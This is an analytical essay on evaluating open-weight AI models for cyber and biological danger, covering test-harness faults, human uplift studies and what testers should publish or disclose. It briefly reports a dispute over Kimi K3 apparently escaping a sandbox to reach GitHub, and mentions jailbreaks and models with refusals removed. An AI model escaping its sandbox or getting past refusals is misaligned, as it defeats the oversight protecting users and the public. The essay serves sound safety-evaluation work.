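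Agarwal's audit suggests that a careful individual can find serious faults, but that working alone makes it easier to miss others. Agarwal found the blocked questions and the judges' errors, but published a margin of error that was too narrow and combined two changes in one comparison. A statistician could have caught both problems beforehand without special access to Kimi K3.

### One harness for many testers

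With a shared harness, testers don't each have to write a scorer, and a correction can reach everyone who updates. But sharing a harness also spreads mistakes. Everyone who ran the faulty password challenge with the standard instructions had the same fault in their test, so their results could have matched perfectly and all been wrong.

Using the same test doesn't guarantee the same settings either. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that GPT-4.1, an older model, succeeded on CyberGym 3.45% of the time at the level with the least help and 17.12% at the level with the most. A fivefold improvement could come entirely from an easier setting, so a CyberGym score is incomplete without its level.

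It isn't always clear who is responsible for a bad setting. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes a dispute between UK AISI and the company Frontier Security. Frontier said Kimi K3 had escaped the sandbox and reached GitHub, a website for sharing code, although Frontier hadn't intentionally enabled internet access. UK AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users must configure Inspect for their own needs. Whoever was right, internet access can affect the score as well as safety, because a model that can reach GitHub may find code or solutions that help with the test.

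Tool makers could have the harness look for the most common faults automatically:

| Fault | What the harness could do |
|---|---|
| Filtered questions | Count blank answers separately and warn the tester when there are many |
| Remembered code | Flag long passages that match public code the model didn't open |
| Wrong marks | Try the scorer on a correct answer and an empty one before the run |
| Luck | Print the number of attempts and a margin of error that allows for repeated tasks |
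| Evaluation awareness | Offer EvalDetectBench as an extra step, since it works with any Inspect test |
| Mismatched settings | Put the software version, difficulty level and internet access next to the score |

Most of these checks would need few resources compared with running the model, and they would help newcomers most. Matching code against everything publicly available would be harder, but a harness could at least compare transcripts with the original files used to build the test.

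Automatic checks can contain mistakes too, so important results need independent confirmation. Two testers who run the same version of Inspect Evals use the same instructions and scorer, and perhaps the same judge model, so getting the same result shows only that it's repeatable. To check whether it's right, one of them needs to use a separately written scorer or read the transcripts.

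## Moving from a score to a claim about danger

A correct score can still be a poor guide to danger. Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam got 61% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work with pathogens that could serve as weapons. Expert biologists answering questions in their own fields had a median score below 31%. The 12 other open-weight models that Reflection AI tested also beat the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open-weight models.

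The high score and the low rating could both be right. Whether Beam is dangerous depends on whether people succeed more often with it, whether they could do as well with something they already have, and whether a lack of knowledge was stopping them.

### The comparison a sound claim needs

A study that could support a claim about danger would give the same task, or a safe substitute for it, to three groups. One group has the new model and the internet, another has only the internet, and a third has the internet and the best model already available. Two subtractions then give the results that matter:

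- uplift = success rate with the new model − success rate without any model
- added uplift = success rate with the new model − success rate with the best existing alternative

Suppose each group has 100 people, and 12 succeed with the new model, 10 with the existing model and 4 with only the internet. The uplift over the internet is 8 percentage points, but the new model adds only 2 points to what people could already do with the existing one. A critic who says the new model triples the success rate and a developer who says it changes little could therefore both be right. An estimate of marginal risk starts from the 2-point difference, but it also depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do.

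Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to express uplift as a ratio, in this example 12 ÷ 4, or 3. Ratios are easy to compare across studies, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% also gives 3. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, a single lucky success could trigger that warning.

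They also recommend testing the model on its own, to see whether the person contributes anything. Ready-made tests already do this part cheaply.

A text test can miss most of a task. Suppose an attacker needs both good instructions and successful laboratory work, and the two are independent. If a model raises the chance of good instructions from 20% to 60%, but the laboratory work still succeeds only 5% of the time, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 3%. The text test would show a gain of 40 percentage points, while the gain for the whole task would be 2 percentage points.

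### The 2023 hackathon

Early public evidence about chatbots and biological weapons lacked these comparisons. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested possible pandemic pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. The exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found without a chatbot.

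*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon later that year that tested an open-weight model. The 17 participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They pretended to be bioterrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus and stated their purpose openly. The organisers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, which makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

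Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, which was the largest open-weight language model at the time. One was Meta's own version, with its safeguards intact. Outside developers had trained the other, nicknamed "Spicy", not to refuse requests, and the organisers trained it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers that the models mentioned. Afterwards the organisers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the key information.

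Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the Spicy version almost always tried to help. In the one to three hours available, no participant obtained enough information to acquire the virus, although one came very close. The organisers, who already knew what to ask, could get all the key information from the Spicy version in less than an hour. The extra training on virology papers made no noticeable difference.

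Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance.

The hackathon showed what happens when a model stops refusing. It didn't measure uplift, because nobody attempted the task with only the internet. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that models can be dangerous without supplying secret information, because they make public information quicker and easier to use. That is plausible, but a control group would have shown whether people get further with a model than with a search engine.

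#### The critics and the replies

The best-known criticism is *Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn. 1a3orn checked the biological evidence cited in a policy paper on open models and found that much of it led back to the MIT class. 1a3orn said the hackathon paper had the same faults. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that a number of AI researchers shared the post.

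1a3orn set two conditions for evidence against open models. The evidence should show that people couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere (the "Principle of Substitution") and that lack of information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon (the "Blocker Principle"). If nearly all the difficulty lies in equipment, materials and laboratory work, a model that teaches better removes little of it.

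One of the hackathon paper's authors accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that a group using only a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous. The author also agreed that the paper didn't show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but still expected future models to do so because they would act as cheap expert tutors.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee said that people in the field often rely on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, but admitted that someone could misinterpret secret evidence too. Another commenter replied that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information should make its public reasoning exceptionally clear. One supporter of open source called the claim that AI can't help with bioweapons "ultimately a losing argument", because AI was becoming useful for so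 many other things.

The critics were right that the hackathon couldn't show uplift without a control group, but that doesn't mean the risk was low. The Blocker Principle also needs care, because in the earlier example better instructions tripled the total chance of success, even though the laboratory step kept it small. That increase could matter if many people tried, but it would matter very little if the laboratory step is close to impossible for novices. Only a study that puts people in a laboratory can find out whether it is.

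### RAND's controlled exercise

RAND, a US research institute, ran an exercise with a control group. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) report the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams of experts played malicious groups planning a biological attack. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), some teams had only the internet and others also had a language model. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

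The researchers found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. This was much better evidence than the hackathon had produced, but Walsh (2024) said in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the findings should not be considered conclusive. RAND recruited only 15 groups, and the researchers acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each one. With so few groups, one unusually able member could hide a modest effect or create a false one. The exercise also stopped at the planning stage, and experts may have needed the models less than novices would.

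### Novices at a computer

By 2026, researchers had reported much larger effects, at least for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours.

Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants could consult several at once.

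| Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, dividing a DNA sequence | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |

Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on both of the first two tests. The experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%.

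Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so they grow faster than the success rate. The adjusted success rate rose by about 12 points, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large effect, but the ratio is roughly 3.5, not 4.16.

The exception in the last row may be the most useful result for the argument about substitution. Everyone attempting that task received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed most of the models' advantage. The result is less certain because the participants' instructions were missing a section and the models refused some requests.

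The study has other limits. The written results depend on ten people, and participants knew whether they had a model. A few found some of the questions posted online. The study also compared having a collection of models with having none, so it can't show what any single release would add.

On many tests, a model working alone did better than a novice using one. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, for example, standalone models scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. An easy test of the model alone may therefore overstate what today's novices can do with it, though novices could narrow the gap by learning to rely on the model more.

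### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who gets a good answer from a model still has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that work directly in the randomised trial with 153 participants that CSIS cites. The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no training beyond safety and a general introduction to language models. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Staff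 who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, the 95% range is roughly −9 to +6 points, so the trial can't rule out an uplift of several points.

Other results favoured the models slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

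The models helped with routine procedures but often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

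Both studies mainly used models from mid-2025, so newer models don't explain why the uplift was so much larger on computer tasks. Chan and colleagues also conclude that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The laboratory trial found no sign that trained people benefited more in the cell-growing task, but nearly all its participants were beginners.

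The two studies show that a high score on a biology test isn't enough to predict success in the laboratory. They can't settle what models can do in late 2026.

### Beam and the best existing alternative

Reflection AI tried to measure marginal risk directly. It asked 20 people without scientific training to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours, could consult only their model, and did no laboratory work. An expert then marked the plans on a scale that Reflection AI had commissioned.

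The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and the other nine averaged about 1.1.

Reflection AI says it can conclude only that neither model materially helps novices. Even this limited claim is too strong, because the study had no group working without a model and so couldn't measure uplift. Ten people per group are also too few to rule out occasional success. The user who scored 56 is a reason to look more closely at Kimi K3.

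Refusals may also have affected the comparison. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If refusals held back some Beam users, removing Beam's refusals would shrink the gap.

Reflection AI's study still comes closer to the right question than Beam's score on the pathogen test, because the study compared people using the new model with people using one already available. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* used the web as their baseline and found that their model's weapon recipes added nothing to what was already online. They also assumed that an attacker working at home couldn't make a biological weapon without specialised equipment, which is an example of the Blocker Principle.

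### Why human studies can't run with one command

Harness makers can automate the tasks and the scoring, but not the participants in human studies. Vaccaro and colleagues say that large human studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear much faster. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours. Researchers also have to find a substitute task that is safe but still predicts success at the dangerous one.

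A study needs far more people to detect a smaller effect. In the example at the start of this section, success rose from 4% with the internet to 12% with the new model. A study would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing the new model's 12% from the existing model's 10% would take about 3,800 people in each group. Marginal risk, which developers most often cite to justify a release, is therefore much harder to measure than uplift.

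Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, which would require even more people. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They also say that researchers who want to claim safety should show that any effect is below a limit set in advance. A small study that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show this.

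Nobody could run such a study on every altered version of every open-weight model, but easy tests can help choose which versions to study. If a new model scores about the same as existing open models on several demanding tests, it probably adds little danger, whereas a clear jump is a reason to pay for a human study. Saturated tests such as WMDP's biology questions can't distinguish these two cases.

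Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past human studies to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new human studies to spot-check the predictions or follow up on worrying ones. The idea is attractive but needs many more studies than exist. The gap between computer and laboratory results also suggests that the two kinds of work would need separate predictions.

In cybersecurity, easy tests come closer to showing whether a model is dangerous. A model that breaks into a simulated network has done much of the work of an attack itself, so testers can compare it directly with the best existing open model on the same network. Testers still need a realistic target with active defenders, but they don't always need human participants.

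### Should open models cause concern at lower scores?

One argument for acting on easy tests despite these limits is that better evidence may come too late. Nobody can recall an open-weight model if a human study later finds it dangerous.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, recommends setting the capability threshold for danger lower for open models than for closed ones. Once a model's weights are released, the developer loses control of it and everyone can get it at once, including skilled groups who can remove its safeguards and pass the altered version to people who couldn't have removed them on their own.

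How much lower the threshold should be for open models depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Suppose a model gives would-be attackers 8 points of uplift, and a closed version completely blocks nine out of ten of them. The average uplift across all would-be attackers falls to 0.8 points, so an open model that gives a tenth of the uplift would be just as worrying. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants who had access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. If closed models' safeguards are that weak in practice, there is less reason to set a much lower threshold for open models, although closed models' developers can still improve the safeguards later.

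The potential harm is large enough that even a small uplift could matter. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that significantly help amateurs would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most of those deaths come from a slightly higher chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people by the essay's count. An extra 0.1 percentage points of risk each year would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so the essay's estimate assumes a larger increase or deadlier pandemics. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many capable people would attempt an attack.

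Too much caution also has drawbacks. According to the framework, open models can strengthen society's defences, and a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere. A threshold set too low would also fail to distinguish between models. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, so a rule based on expert-level scores would flag them all.

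A lower threshold is easier to justify for starting a human study than for blocking a release. The study should include a group that works without any model, because comparing each release only with the previous one would hide the gradual increase in danger that OpenAI's researchers warned about in their work on gpt-oss.

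## Deciding what to publish and what it gives attackers

A tester who concludes that an open-weight model adds real danger still has to decide how much of the evidence to publish. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, published evaluations increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers need all of this to judge a score, but the elicitation methods also show attackers how to get more capability from the same model.

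### Information hazards

An information hazard is harm that could come from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in a 2011 paper and distinguished several kinds. Specific details, such as a working attack, are a data hazard. Pointing people towards something already public is an attention hazard, because someone with bad intentions may have overlooked it or not realised how useful it was.

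A test score is at worst an attention hazard. Someone who had never thought of using a model for a particular crime might consider it after reading that the model does well on a related test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports on biology tests could cause this kind of harm. But a score contains no instructions, and anyone with the weights can find out what the model does by trying it.

Testers can release much more than a score, and the risk grows with the detail.

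| What the tester releases | What an attacker could gain | What other readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| A headline score | A hint that the model is worth trying | A warning, and a figure to compare with later models |
| A ranking of models | A quicker choice of model | A way to see whether a new model adds anything |
| Full transcripts | Working methods, and examples to train on | A way to find wrong marks and cheating |
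| The tasks and their scorer | A practice ground with automatic marking | A way to repeat the test |
| An altered model | A ready-made tool | A way to repeat the measurement exactly |

#### Rankings

A published ranking saves an attacker some money, though not much. Running ExploitBench with GLM 5.1 costs roughly $800, so comparing five similar models would cost about $4,000, which a criminal group could afford. The group could also narrow the choice for free using the general coding scores that developers advertise.

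Ranking altered models by hacking skill could save attackers effort. Users have uploaded models with disabled safeguards, and some of these probably work badly because careless training can damage a model's other abilities. A ranking would show everyone, including attackers, which ones work well. Reporting the average and spread of the scores, without naming the best models, would give policymakers almost as much information.

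#### Transcripts

A transcript of a successful attack on recent software is close to a set of instructions and also shows attackers which approaches to skip, while a transcript of a failed attempt at an old puzzle reveals very little. But reviewers need transcripts to find faults such as the remembered code in GLM-5.3's successful runs.

RangeFactory's creators released transcripts under controlled terms. A lone tester may not be able to do that, but can publish a random sample of transcripts from runs on flaws that most users patched long ago, and offer the rest to a few reviewers. The sample should be random because a tester who picks transcripts by hand can leave out the embarrassing ones, even unintentionally.

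#### Altered models

Altered models with weakened refusals are already widely available to download. A report that another model's refusals fail easily therefore gives attackers little help.

A tester has reason not to upload an altered model. When a stronger open-weight model comes out, there may be no good altered version of it for a while, so the first one uploaded gives attackers a head start. The case against uploading is stronger for a model with extra training in a dangerous field. Reviewers rarely need the altered model, since the tester can run their questions on it and send back the answers.

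### Two decisions to publish

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing ABC-Bench creates an attention hazard. To reduce it, they withheld one prompt, about getting past DNA suppliers' safety checks. They argue that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature, and that the paper measures models' abilities but gives no one new help. They judge that the benefits outweigh the risks, partly because major AI companies already use the benchmark to test models before release.

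The argument about public literature doesn't fit the withheld task. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues say the models scored lower on this task because it has no published protocol and the literature doesn't describe the methods it requires. They may have meant that the general idea is public, since they cite earlier work on a simpler way of disguising hazardous orders. But knowing that something is possible doesn't give an attacker a method, and the lack of a published one is a good reason to withhold the prompt.

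A working copy of the scorer could be more dangerous than the prompt. The scorer checks whether a disguised sequence gets past several kinds of screening, so someone trying to evade that screening could use it to test repeated attempts, even without an AI model.

Liu and colleagues were probably right to publish each model's score on the withheld task and how often it refused. Three of the closed models refused every time, while the two open-weight models rarely refused. An attacker could have discovered this with a few trial requests. DNA suppliers have less reason to run such a test themselves, and they learn from the results that freely downloadable models can do part of this work.

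Liu and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that match successive steps on a route to harm, so evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole route. ABC-Bench covers only some of the steps. A public benchmark covering every step would be more informative, but it would also give readers an outline of the route.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the 2026 study of novices using models for biology tasks on a computer, call their paper a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard. They justify publishing it by "informed openness", a principle from biosecurity policy. They argue that hiding the evidence would leave people unaware of a fast-changing risk and delay better rules, training and access controls. They reported combined results and left out practical details that could help with misuse.

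Their argument is convincing because attackers and governments need different information. An attacker only needs to know whether a model helps with one task and can find out in an afternoon, while a government needs a controlled study to measure how much models help people in general.

They also suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may often deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere while a wrong answer can lead to a dead end. Whether to publish this observation is harder to decide, because developers could use it but attackers who read it will check a model's answers more carefully. The harm from publishing it may be small, as 83.1% of the participants who had models already tried to verify the answers.

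### Tests as training material

Someone can also use a set of automatically scored tasks to train a model through reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used on gpt-oss. A ready-made hacking test supplies the tasks, a fresh copy of the target for each attempt and an automatic scorer. They would still need the computers and the software that adjusts the model's weights.

Some tests would be more useful for training than others. Suppose a trainer has the model attempt each task eight times and then favours the better attempts. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, all eight attempts fail, and if the scorer gives only a pass or a fail, the trainer can't tell which attempts were better. With partial credit, some failed attempts score higher than others, so the model can start learning before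 it succeeds. ExploitBench's 16 flags make its results more informative for evaluators, and would also make it more useful for training.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's account confirms that a developer of open-weight models trains them this way, but it doesn't show that Z.ai used outsiders' tests. The company may well have built its own tasks. GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym doesn't show whether Z.ai used outsiders' tests either, because practice on similar tasks could produce the same score.

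OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss included public tests, but a large developer doesn't depend on them. It can pay people to write new tasks or have AI agents assemble them, as RangeFactory did. A small-time criminal probably couldn't afford to train a large model. Public tests would mainly help groups in between, which have enough computing power to train a medium-sized model but no staff to build the tasks.

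How much a published task set would help attackers depends on the field. Cybersecurity already has thousands of public tasks, so one more set adds little. In biology, where demanding tasks are scarce, a single public set with a scorer could make up a large share of the available practice material.

Publishing tasks also makes the test a less useful measure of both people and models. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad public test, after a few participants found its questions online. Some test makers add a marker string to their files so that developers can filter them out of training data, but this works only if developers choose to do so. It is more reliable to publish some of the tasks and keep a matching set private. If a model does much better on the public set, it has probably been exposed to those tasks.

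### Delangue, Papadatos and the defenders' case

Defenders can also use test results, for instance to choose a model that will help in an emergency. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because the guardrails on leading US models blocked the work. Investigators have to show a model the attacker's commands and code, so a filter may not distinguish their requests from an attacker's.

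Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. In remarks reported by The Next Web, he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

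Hugging Face's experience only partly supports Delangue. The company employs skilled engineers, and it used GLM-5.2 to understand a break-in it had already detected. Many hospitals have nobody who could do the same. Better support comes from Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. When a maintainer fixes one of these flaws, everyone who installs the update benefits.

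But Papadatos's point about speed applies to updates too. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to identify the flaw, then target organisations that haven't yet installed it. Attackers are already using open-source tools of this kind. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

Delangue and Papadatos disagree mainly about whether to release powerful models, and SaferAI itself published GLM-5.2's test scores. Once a model's weights are out, the fact that defenders act slowly is a reason to test it early and to tell them the results before everyone else.

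### Why coordinated disclosure fits released weights badly

Software security has a well-established way of telling the right people first, called coordinated disclosure:

1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker.
2. They agree on a deadline, or the finder sets one. Ninety days is common.
3. The maker prepares a fix and sends it to users.
4. The finder publishes the details after the fix appears or the deadline passes.

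Wang and colleagues followed this procedure for the new flaws they found with CyberGym. The delay gives the maker time to protect users before attackers learn the details, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem.

The same approach can work for a closed model. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can add protections on their own servers that apply to every user.

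#### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside safety assessors that adopt part of this approach. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them and could ask for redactions. OpenAI also says its assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions.

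In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The rules for this work, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include responsible disclosure periods. Some of the organisations have also published their own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will see the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

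Apollo Research has similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Readers of a redacted report will at least know that evidence is missing and whether it matters, though they won't be able to check it.

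#### What changes with downloaded weights

Someone who tests a downloaded open-weight model doesn't need an agreement like these, and has less to gain by delaying publication. The developer can improve the next version or put a filter on its own service, but it can't repair the copies that people already have. If the tester waits for a fix that will never reach those copies, attackers can keep using the weakness while defenders don't know about it.

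The developer may not reply. Z.ai, for example, didn't answer TechCrunch's questions for a story on GLM-5.2's safety. A tester who waits for a developer's reply before publishing therefore needs a firm deadline.

Coordinated disclosure makes much more sense before the weights are released, because a developer that learns of a serious problem can still retrain the model, delay the release or cancel it. OpenAI's outside reviewers had a chance to report problems before gpt-oss was released, and Z.ai created a shorter opportunity by announcing GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to release the weights. Most independent testers can't test a model until they can download it.

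### Whom to tell

The most useful person to tell is whoever can still do something about the finding, which often isn't the model's developer.

| Finding | Who can act | What they can do | How long to wait before publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown flaw in real software | The software's maintainers | Fix it for everyone who updates | Until the fix appears, or about 90 days |
| A weak filter on a hosted copy | The hosting company | Change the filter | Days or weeks |
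| Weak refusals in downloaded weights | The developer | Improve the next version | Little reason to wait |
| A jump in hacking ability | Government institutes and security teams | Repeat the test and strengthen defences | A short, fixed period |
| A way past DNA suppliers' checks | DNA suppliers and biosecurity groups | Improve the checks | Until they have acted, and keep the method private afterwards |
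| A mistake in the test | The test's maintainers | Correct it for every user | No need to wait |

A finding can belong in more than one row. If a model writes a working attack on a current web browser, the browser's maker needs the details of the flaw, while CAISI or UK AISI needs to know that a free model can write such an attack. Neither needs the full finding. For example, the browser's maker can fix the flaw without the tester's prompts.

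A hobbyist may not know whom to contact or may worry about the legal consequences. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three remedies: a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that legally protect good-faith testers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

The shared system matters most for open-weight models. Developers often build new models on top of existing open ones, and several companies may host the same weights, so a weakness in one model can affect dozens of products. A single tester is unlikely to find everyone who makes those products. But a central collection of unpublished weaknesses would be valuable to attackers, so whoever ran it would need strong security and a rule for deleting or publishing old reports.

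Legal protection is more useful for testing closed models, where a company can revoke a tester's access or accuse them of breaking its terms. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines face less of that risk. They could still get into trouble if a test reaches somebody else's computer, and a promise from the model's developer wouldn't protect them from its owner.

### An imagined result

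Suppose a doctoral student tests Model A, an open-weight model released last week, on 60 tasks that involve building attacks that exploit known, patched software flaws. Model A solves six with the harness's default settings. The student then writes better tools and raises the token budget, and Model A solves 24. Model B, the best existing open-weight model, solves eight with the same tools and budget. One of Model A's attempts also crashes the current version of a popular image-processing library.

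The student first reads the successful transcripts. In two of them, Model A found the answer in a leftover file, so its score falls to 22. Model B's eight successes are valid. The gap is 14 tasks, or 23 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 38 points if the tasks are independent. The gap is unlikely to be due to luck, so Model A probably makes attackers more capable.

The crash is the most urgent because it may come from an unknown flaw in software that many people use. The student reports it to the library's maintainers that day, and keeps the crashing file and the transcript of that run private until the maintainers release a fix or 90 days pass.

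Next, the student sends the full results to a government institute, sends a summary to Model A's developer and the main companies that host it, and tells them all that the scores will come out in two weeks. That may be long enough for the institute to repeat part of the test and for the hosts to adjust their filters. Waiting three months would achieve little more, because nobody can patch the downloaded copies and other people will soon notice what the model can do.

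The student then publishes the following:

- both models' scores, with the number of tasks and attempts
- the default score, so that readers can see how much the set-up mattered
- the token budget and a general description of the tools
- transcripts from the default runs.

Model B's score has to be included even though it creates a small ranking, because readers can't judge what Model A adds without it.

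The student keeps the tools private because they raised Model A's score from six tasks to 22 and an attacker could use them immediately. The transcripts from those runs also stay private, because they show the tools in use. The institute and two outside reviewers can see both.

If Model A had only matched Model B, the student could publish the scores immediately and would have less reason to keep the tools private. If similar tools were already free online, withholding the student's would protect nobody. If the test had involved pathogens, the student should also withhold the tasks and all the transcripts, and should consult a biosecurity group before publishing even the score.

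The drawback of withholding the tools is that most readers won't be able to check the score of 22, and Model A's developer can reasonably complain that it can't either. That complaint will be much weaker if the institute repeats the test and publicly confirms the result. If the institute never replies, the student could let the developer run the tools under supervision, so that it could challenge the score without the tools being put online.

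## Judging what outside testing has added so far

The early-warning argument for easy testing is that if many outsiders test each new open-weight model quickly, defenders should learn what it can do before attackers make full use of it. This only helps if someone uses the time, just as telling an institute about a dangerous model two weeks early does. Three releases from the summer of 2026 show how this has worked in practice.

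| Model | First available | Weights available | Early outside result | Government result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June, to Z.ai's coding subscribers | 16 June | 22 June | 17 July |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, from Moonshot | Due by 27 July | 23 July | 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About two weeks later | 14 August | 17 September |

### GLM-5.2: companies were first

Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, so outsiders supplied nearly all the evidence. Semgrep noticed the model on social media and added it to its existing test for missing permission checks. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published six days after the weights, reported that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Code on that test, at a cost of about 17 cents per flaw found.

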